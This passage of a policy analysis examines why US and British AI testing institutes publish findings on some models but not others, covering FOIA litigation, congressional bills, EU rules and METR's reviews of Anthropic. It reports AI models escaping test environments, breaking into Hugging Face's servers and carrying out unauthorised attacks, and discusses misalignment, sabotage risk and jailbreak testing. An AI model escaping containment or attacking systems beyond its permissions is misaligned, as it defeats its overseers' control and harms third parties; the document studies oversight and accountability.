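Neither institute has a legal duty to publish its findings. Anyone who wants more of them published has to persuade officials, sue them or change the law. Members of Congress and an American advocacy group tried all three in 2026, with little success so far.

### Two letters about Chinese models

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on 26 June, about two weeks after the press reported the order to stop publishing. He addressed the letter to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, with a copy to the commerce secretary. Budd (2026) asked the two men to allow publication of CAISI's research "to the extent possible". His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), made the request sound firmer than it was.

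Budd cited only two CAISI reports, both on DeepSeek's models, and praised CAISI for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". He also wrote that leading laboratories invite outsiders to look for vulnerabilities, and that researchers benefit when the findings are open. He did not ask for reports on American models, though this would be a good argument for them.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Howard Lutnick on 13 August. He complained that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the White House's 2025 plan required it to study them (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, and asked Lutnick to justify blocking CAISI's assessment reports. Only this last question could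 apply to American models.

Khanna warned that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment onto the open internet. He did not mention that in July, OpenAI models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) cites an outside investigation which found that about 700 AI agents took part in that attack.

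CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report three weeks after Budd sent his letter, but there is no evidence that the letter influenced it. Khanna had asked for answers by 1 September. CAISI's next assessment, of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, covered only hacking, so Khanna's letter had not led CAISI to resume publishing censorship scores by then.

Both men probably chose the argument most likely to work on this administration. A politician risks little by demanding more reports on Chinese models, while one who demands reports on OpenAI or Anthropic may be accused of helping China. But officials could have granted both requests in full without publishing anything about an American model.

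### A lawsuit over the rules for testing

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested records on the secret framework under which the government tests American models. It sent the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) sought the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for it. It also sought the same kinds of information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched in July.

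The group did not ask for test results. It said it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds, and it did not send the request to NIST. If the group won everything it asked for, the records would show how the government decides which models to review and who gets early access, but not what testers found.

The rules would still be useful because they could show whether CAISI may publish anything about a model it tests this way. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework is meant to set out confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, so it excludes the best-known Chinese models.

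Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to speed up the response. It argued that the records would soon be out of date because developers release new models every few weeks. Ordinary requests can take months. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal backlog of FOIA requests reached a record in fiscal 2025, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer even simple requests.

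The first release came within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described 132 pages from the White House science office, almost entirely blacked out. The pages showed little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

In a joint report filed with the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, and the legal authority for both programs. The Information reported that the government refused to produce key documents despite an agreement that month.

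ONCD refused the request in a letter on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and its index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, all of which the government withheld.

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
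| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI laboratories about trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Protect Democracy had asked what legal authority the government relied on, and the government pointed to the second record, a draft that predates the executive order. The draft apparently includes a discussion with Justice Department lawyers about the government's powers, so it may contain the answer, but the public still doesn't know which statute, if any, supports the framework. The index lists no record of the terms for GOLD EAGLE.

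### The exemptions in American and British law

The US Freedom of Information Act gives anyone a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The US government relied on four of these exemptions, and Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has a rough counterpart to each.

| What the exemption protects | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Exemption 1, for properly classified records | Section 24; section 23 for material from or about the security agencies |
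| Information that another law keeps secret | Exemption 3 | Section 44 |
| Companies' confidential information | Exemption 4 | Sections 41 and 43 |
| Internal deliberation and legal advice | Exemption 5 | Sections 35, 36 and 42 |

The government's use of Exemption 1 to withhold the framework is hard to reconcile with what an official said in August. According to Protect Democracy, when asked why the White House would not release the text, the official replied that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean it would "broadcast them to everyone". The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the document later, which US rules allow under certain conditions even after it receives a request.

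A judge would look at what disclosure might reveal. In a 2025 case about intelligence records, according to a Department of Justice summary, the court treated Exemptions 1 and 3 as raising much the same question: whether disclosure would expose intelligence activities, sources or methods. A list of hacking tests might well do that, but purely procedural rules probably wouldn't. Agencies also normally have to release any harmless part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the rest.

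Exemption 5 also looks like a weak basis for withholding the framework itself. It protects frank discussion before officials reach a decision, but it generally doesn't let an agency keep its final policy secret, and the White House had announced that the framework was complete. The government has also claimed the separate privilege for presidential communications, which may be harder to defeat. Its case for withholding the draft order is much stronger, because Exemption 5 is meant to protect drafts that contain legal advice.

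Exemption 4 matters most for test results. It covers commercial information "obtained from a person", and a company counts as a person. The government says it compiled the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which fit that description fairly well. A score that CAISI measured itself is different because the company never supplied it. OpenAI could reasonably object to the release of its internal documents on safeguards, but it would have a harder time justifying the withholding of CAISI's finding that it broke those safeguards in half of its attempts.

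British law makes a similar distinction. Section 41 protects information that an authority received from someone else in confidence, so it applies more readily to a developer's documents than to the AI Security Institute's own measurements. Section 43 is broader because it also covers information likely to harm a company's commercial interests, which could include a bad safeguard result. But officials applying section 43 must weigh the harm against the public interest in disclosure. Congress wrote no such general test into the American exemptions used here.

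The British institute's closeness to the intelligence agencies may be a bigger obstacle to disclosure than commercial secrecy. Section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act exempts material that comes from GCHQ or relates to it, with no public interest test. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre helped the institute design its hardest simulated networks, so some of the most interesting hacking results might be permanently exempt.

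Freedom of information requests are therefore a poor way to get test results in either country, because requesters receive, at best, old records with gaps. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress could settle the matter by requiring publication. Three bills show how differently its members would go about testing AI models.

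The most modest bill, from the Republican Jay Obernolte, would put CAISI into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan and four others, has the most detail on publishing findings. In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025.

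| | CAISI bill | FRONTIER Act | Hawley and Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the models | CAISI | Licensed private auditors | Energy Department |
| Compulsory access | None reported | Yes, for the largest developers | Yes, for advanced systems |
| Who receives the findings | CAISI | Commerce Department and the developer | Energy Department and the developer, with wider lessons for Congress |
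| Duty to publish | None reported | Summary and redacted report | None for individual models |

The CAISI bill would make the center's existence more secure and increase its funding. Roll Call reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the current ceiling. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it so that the committee could settle the figure later. The bill would also rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

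A similar provision appears in a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft would have CAISI evaluate AI systems from the United States and its competitors, under a director appointed by the commerce secretary. American models would then clearly be part of CAISI's job, but a director who owes the position to the secretary would still find it difficult to publish a report that the secretary disliked. Neither account suggests that developers would have to hand over models or that CAISI would have to publish its findings.

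Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require developers of advanced systems to join an Energy Department testing program and to supply code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not release its model, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day if it did. This would almost completely end government testers' dependence on developers' consent for access to American closed models. But the tests would be partly classified, and the department would report its findings on each model to the developer, so the public could still learn as little as it does now.

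### What the FRONTIER Act would make public

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the three with a strong publication clause. It would apply most strictly to "very large" developers, those that over three years have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to hire an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor would get "timely access upon request" to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to describe any important limits on that access in its report.

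At least every six months, the auditor would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time. Within 30 days the developer would have to post a summary of the findings and a copy of the report on its website. A developer that failed to do so could be fined up to $1 million a day.

Companies could redact trade secrets, details of safeguards, and anything that might endanger public safety or national security. They would have to describe and justify each redaction, and federal or state law officers could ask the department to review any that seemed too broad. This would be much better than the present arrangement, in which a company can leave out a bad result without outsiders knowing it exists.

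The clause would have auditors judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks are adequate, not publish test scores for each model. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A report might therefore never mention an AI agent that attackers can easily trick into giving away one customer's password.

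The bill would also exempt the reports the department receives from freedom of information requests. If a company redacted too much and the department accepted it, a journalist or a group like Protect Democracy could not use that law to request the missing pages. The exemption may encourage auditors to write frankly, but it leaves readers dependent on a department that is also responsible for promoting American industry.

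Under the bill, the developer would choose its auditor from the licensed organisations and pay for the audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse assign auditors to companies, funded by an industry fee. That would remove much of an auditor's incentive to be lenient to keep a client. The bill instead relies on conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a licence.

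Few if any of the Chinese developers whose models CAISI has assessed are likely to spend enough to meet the law's thresholds for needing an auditor, while several American companies clearly do. The law would therefore produce regular public reports mainly on American developers, the reverse of what CAISI does now.

The first of those reports could appear more than two years after the bill became law. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable auditor got its licence, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire an auditor, which could take another six months to report. Publication could take 30 more days.

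The bill's chances are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it in early September as still in the House energy and commerce committee. The escape of OpenAI's models in July gave its supporters a new argument, and Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, mentioned the escape in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models during tests.

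Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### Britain's postponed AI bill

In Britain the government promised a law and then put it off. Labour's 2024 manifesto proposed binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the idea without naming a bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle said that legislation would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with some independence from ministers, and make the voluntary testing agreements binding, but the agreements were still voluntary in 2026.

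Such a law would have helped when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, although a British statute could not easily have overridden a White House request to an American company. To make results public, Parliament would also have had to require publication, or at least let the institute's director publish without a minister's approval.

One advantage of the institute's lack of a statute is that officials can change its publication policy without asking Parliament. This allowed it to move from anonymous results to named reports within four months, though ministers could reverse the change just as quickly.

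Parliament has found out little by asking ministers which developers grant or refuse access. Select committees can question officials in public, but they can't order a government department to produce its papers. Only a vote of the whole House of Commons can do that, and a government with a majority can usually defeat the motion.

Committees have more power, at least formally, over private companies and people in Britain. In 2018 the Commons culture committee used this power to obtain internal Facebook documents from the head of an American software company who was visiting London, and then published many of them. A committee could try to obtain the findings that the institute sends to developers in a similar way, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have offices in Britain. This would be aggressive, and the companies might respond by sharing less with the institute.

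The public reports on Huawei are a more encouraging precedent. The Intelligence and Security Committee had no power to order them, but its criticism in 2013 led to them because it had identified a specific weakness that ministers needed to respond to.

### Compulsory access in the European Union

The European Union has already given its testers the powers that the British government promised. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is obeying the law, or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

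The developer must then provide access through its normal interface or by other technical means, including source code. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, so the French developer Mistral has to comply just as OpenAI and DeepSeek do.

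The EU AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish its evaluation results, and it obliges officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The office's powers under the Act give it little reason to fear that a developer will cut off its access, but it could still examine a model, negotiate improvements with the company and tell the public nothing. The EU's example suggests that a law on access needs a separate clause on publication if it is meant to inform customers.

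### Car crash tests

The United States already has a publication duty of this kind for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests new cars and gives them up to five stars. Federal law requires the transportation secretary to give buyers safety information that lets them compare models, and carmakers must show the ratings on window stickers. The duty covers American cars as well as foreign ones, even though the government also wants American carmakers to sell cars.

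The Federation of American Scientists uses crash tests to argue that nobody should have to rely on a manufacturer's own assessment. The comparison is slightly inaccurate, because American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet the minimum safety standards. Buyers can check the companies' claims against the star ratings, which come from a separate program.

The agency buys the cars it crashes from dealers, so it does not need the manufacturer's permission. CAISI could similarly use ordinary paid accounts to test how well the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini resist jailbreaks and hijacking. It would need a legal guarantee that developers could not close its accounts for breaking their rules.

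AI models would be harder to rate fairly than cars. A car stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but a developer can change a model's filters overnight, so each rating would need a date and regular retesting. Carmakers know the crash tests in advance and design for them, but this does little harm because a car that protects its driver in the test should do so in similar crashes. A model trained to refuse last year's jailbreaks may fail against a new one, so testers would have to keep inventing attacks and keep the latest ones secret.

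## What the cases have in common, and which explanation fits them

What became public in these cases depended on the choices of officials and developers. The table applies the five questions from the first section to every case that produced findings.

| Case | Whose product | Access | Kind of finding | Did the tester name it? | Who published, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | American | Closed, early versions | Capability; safeguards for Claude only | Yes | Both institutes, two to four weeks after release |
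| DeepSeek, 2025 | Chinese | Open-weight | Capability, safeguards, censorship | Yes | CAISI, September 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking to GLM-5.3 | Chinese | Open-weight (Kimi K3 still hosted) | Mostly capability | Yes | CAISI, once with UK AISI, usually within about five weeks of release |
| ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's filters | American | Closed, special access | Safeguards | No | The developers, September 2025 |
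| Fable 5 | American | Closed | Safeguards | No | Anthropic, in one sentence, June 2026 |
| British colour labels and Trends Report | Not disclosed | Closed and open-weight | Capability and safeguards | No | UK AISI, May 2024 and December 2025 |
| British reports of 2026 | American | Closed, often with safeguards off | Capability and behaviour | Yes | UK AISI, April to December 2026 |
| Huawei | Chinese | Private code, supplied by Huawei | Faults in software | Yes | Oversight Board, 2015 to 2021 |

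Whenever government testers assessed a Chinese model on its own, they named it. Whether they named American models varied by country, year and type of finding. Since January 2025, both institutes have published hacking scores for named American models, though CAISI has done so only as reference scores. Neither appears to have published a full safeguard result for a named American model.

### Five explanations and their predictions

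The nonprofit evaluator METR has openly described how depending on companies for access affects its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this had affected the exercise. Any company could withdraw without the public finding out. METR contested relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. If government testers behave the same way, they are likely to be guarded about closed models from any country and frank about open-weight ones.

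Others blame the political mandate. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece excerpted by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw the renaming of the American institute as a pivot from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. CAISI itself cited its mandate when it announced the DeepSeek results, writing that the White House's AI Action Plan directs it to "publish evaluations of frontier models from the PRC". The clause is about political slant and censorship, and CAISI reads it broadly. If the mandate determines what is published, reports should differ by the model's nationality, whatever access the institute had, and the difference should appear in 2025.

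Officials who favour secrecy worry that attackers could learn from a report. In *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, Hsiao (2026) described the June instruction as an order to stop public reports on the capabilities of leading models. If this worry explains the cases, the institutes would say least about the most capable models, and nationality would matter only because the most capable ones are American.

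OpenAI and Anthropic argue for repairing flaws in private. That should delay a report on a flaw until the flaw is repaired, but it should not delay findings about a model's capabilities.

Finally, CAISI may write little because it lacks money. ABC News reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers by August 2026 to give CAISI more money and support, so at least one of the companies it tests would like it to be stronger. A shortage of money should lead to few reports of any kind, whichever country's models they cover.

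These explanations overlap, and most of the cases fit two or three of them. They give different answers in three places.

| Explanation | CAISI report on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss? | British named reports on closed American models? | CAISI reports on Chinese models after June 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access dependence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Political mandate | No | Yes, since Britain's mandate covers all models | Yes |
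| Security secrecy | Yes | Not on the strongest | Only on weaker models |
| Private repair | Yes, promptly | Yes, after repairs | Yes |
| Small budget | Perhaps | Yes, since Britain has more money | A few |
| What happened | None | At least six findings | Three |

### An American model that anyone can download

CAISI used gpt-oss as a reference model in its reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking, but has never published a separate assessment of it.

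Most of the explanations don't fit this case well. CAISI needed nobody's permission to test the model and had already published its hacking scores, so secrecy is an unlikely reason. Private repair doesn't apply because the weights had been released and couldn't be withdrawn, and a short report would have taken little work. Only the political mandate easily explains why CAISI would publish nothing.

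But the missing report has two other possible explanations. One is that CAISI depends on OpenAI for early access to its closed models, even though it doesn't need permission to test gpt-oss. A harsh report could make OpenAI less willing to share its next closed model early. How CAISI treated an open-weight model from an American developer with no closed models would show whether this explanation is right, but none of the cases involves such a model.

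The other explanation is that CAISI may have chosen the strongest new open-weight models, which were Chinese. An official with no interest in politics might have picked the same ones. But popularity would have been an equally good reason to choose a model, and gpt-oss was more popular than DeepSeek's R1.

CAISI's choice of American models for its DeepSeek comparison raises a similar question. MeriTalk pointed out that the comparison did not include xAI's Grok, which others had found to generate misinformation and hateful language. Including Grok might have made the American side look worse. CAISI may have left it out for practical reasons, but it did not need an agreement with xAI to test a product sold to the public.

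The gpt-oss case is therefore evidence against a simple version of access dependence, in which testers are frank about every model they can get without asking for access. It is weaker evidence for the political explanation, because CAISI may have had other reasons to concentrate on Chinese open-weight models.

### Britain's named reports

UK AISI depends on developers for access at least as much as CAISI does, and it can't threaten them with export controls. It still published reports naming the two companies whose models it most wanted to test. Dependence on access is evidently not enough to stop a government tester from publishing such reports, as the Huawei reports had already shown.

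A weaker version of the access explanation fits the British reports better. The institute may feel free to publish hacking scores but be more reluctant to embarrass a company over its safeguards. Its 2026 reports that name a model are mostly about hacking, while the Trends Report gives the times its experts needed to break particular safeguards without saying whose safeguards they were.

The two critical reports on how models behaved are only partial exceptions, because the August incident would have been hard to keep secret and OpenAI had already published the first results on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks. Even so, the institute could have left out its unfavourable comparison with OpenAI's older models.

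Secrecy is a poor explanation for these cases. UK AISI became more open about model names as the models became more dangerous, and its December report covered the strongest hacking models it had tested. The British government evidently believed that it could give organisations a useful warning without explaining how to carry out the attacks.

The two institutes' budgets explain less than they seem to. CAISI had about an eighth of the British institute's money, yet it published six assessments of Chinese models in the year from September 2025. If it had chosen those six subjects at random from a list that was half American, the chance that all six were Chinese would have been one in 64. CAISI did not choose at random, but lack of money alone would not have made its choices so one-sided. Money may still matter in combination with access, because a report on a closed model probably takes more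 negotiation and legal work than one on a model anyone can download.

None of the five explanations accounts for why the British institute switched from anonymizing models in its results to naming them between December 2025 and April 2026. There was no known change in its mandate or its reliance on voluntary access. The most likely cause is that models had begun to take over whole simulated networks, which made it more urgent to warn about particular models. The institute has not confirmed this.

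### CAISI's reports after the June instruction

CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 after officials reportedly told it to stop. NIST's news list includes all three but no new assessment of an American model. At first sight, this is the clearest evidence that what CAISI publishes depends on a model's nationality.

Secrecy could also explain this list. A foreign intelligence service can download GLM-5.3 and measure its hacking ability, so a public report reveals little, but it can't do the same with a closed American model. Officials who cared only about security might therefore allow reports on open-weight models, including all the reports on Chinese models, and stop the rest. The White House made a similar distinction when it limited its secret testing framework to closed models.

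But such a rule would not explain why CAISI could publish the hacking scores of Mythos Preview, a closed model, in its GLM-5.2 report.

The institutes tested Kimi K3 while Moonshot still controlled the weights, so it was briefly a closed Chinese model. They reported plainly that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. If dependence on developers for access shaped their reporting, we would expect more caution here. But Moonshot was about to release the weights anyway, and neither institute had an obvious relationship with the company to protect.

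The timing of the earlier gap also fits the mandate fairly well. The American institute published no major assessment of any country's model between the hijacking study of January 2025 and the DeepSeek report that September. When it resumed, two months after the White House plan, it published only on Chinese models. But the new administration, the new name and the plan all arrived within half a year, so the dates don't establish which mattered most.

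### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR, a private evaluator, offers another test of access dependence. On 20 October 2026, three of its researchers criticised Anthropic, which had the right to stop them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

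Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

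Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, its feedback led to minor changes in wording and method and did not alter any of their conclusions. METR had also criticised Anthropic's reasoning before. In March METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised version.

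So an evaluator can depend on a company for its evidence, give it a veto, and still criticise it in public. The October review doesn't show that this is normal, because if Anthropic had vetoed a harsher review, outsiders might never have heard of it. METR also agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, which made the review easier to accept. Nobody yet knows whether Anthropic would be as tolerant of a finding that one of its models was too dangerous to keep using. And METR doesn't answer to a minister who wants Anthropic to invest in the country, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how a government institute would respond to political pressure.

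The review also relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. For its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR got much deeper access but faced more restrictions on what it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

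METR could still publish its main conclusions, including an unwelcome one. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Cotra had warned of this problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that the science of these risks is too young to have settled standards for auditors to apply, and that nobody can develop such standards from opaque judgments.

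METR had at least secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A similar notice in a CAISI or UK AISI report would show whether a developer had influenced the text, without revealing any secrets.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

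The point about authority is correct, and CAISI and UK AISI have the same weakness whenever they rely on voluntary agreements. The point about friendships is harder to assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, but that rule doesn't cover social ties. METR's October review, published a month after Gyges's article, suggests that those ties had not prevented serious criticism.

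### What commentators made of the new names

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research institute AI Now, responded to the British institute's renaming by welcoming signs that it might investigate the risks of using frontier models in defence. But she feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear these systems before they were ready, and wanted evaluation to be "insulated from industry partnerships".

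The institute's public reports since then have not been superficial, and none of them certifies a model as safe. But they don't address her main concern, because they cover simulated company networks and agents' behaviour rather than military systems. UK AISI also lacks the insulation she asked for, since it still does joint research with companies it tests.

Opinions on the American renaming were more divided. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quoted Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the renaming a "continuation of the Institute's core mission". Carson approved of CAISI's focus on the risks of both domestic and foreign models, and asked Congress to give it enough resources and authority.

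Carson and Carvao were each right about a different part of CAISI's work. Testing continued, as Carson expected, and CAISI found serious flaws in American products. Public accountability declined, as Carvao feared, because CAISI left it to the developers to disclose its findings on those products. If Carvao meant that the government would stop caring about risk, he was too pessimistic, because a year later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a weakness in their safeguards.

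Defenders of the institutes' discretion usually argue that private cooperation finds and repairs more faults than publicity does. Anthropic makes a related case for embedded evaluators. It says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the evidence to outsiders who publish their conclusions. This makes sense for training methods and working attacks, but it is a poor reason to withhold success rates or repair dates.

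Public criticism of Huawei at least let network operators and ministers know that its engineering was poor, so they could plan for it. Defenders of discretion could also point out that the engineering stayed poor through years of that criticism.

### Where the evidence runs out

Nobody outside the institutes can count the findings they withheld. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, most of them apparently of American models. The published record would look the same whether 30 of these had found nothing new, in which case CAISI did little more than decide not to publish dull reports, or had found serious weaknesses, in which case it kept important warnings from the public.

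The number of unpublished evaluations of Chinese models is also unknown. CAISI may have published nearly everything it learned about these models, or only the results that suited the US government. The fairer tone of its later reports makes the second possibility somewhat less likely.

A softened report is even harder to detect than an unpublished one. METR acknowledged that companies removed interesting supporting details from its Frontier Risk Report, and that it did not always mention this in the text. If a government report lost a paragraph in the same way, readers would have no reason to suspect it. UK AISI's named reports show that the institute can criticise American developers, but they do not show how much stronger the drafts may have been.

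The evidence also can't show how the American mandate works in practice. A senior official may have told CAISI not to publish on American models even before June 2026. Equally, its staff may have concluded from the July 2025 plan that such a report would be unwelcome, and never proposed one. A court could order the release of a written instruction, if one exists, but not of a report that staff decided not to write.
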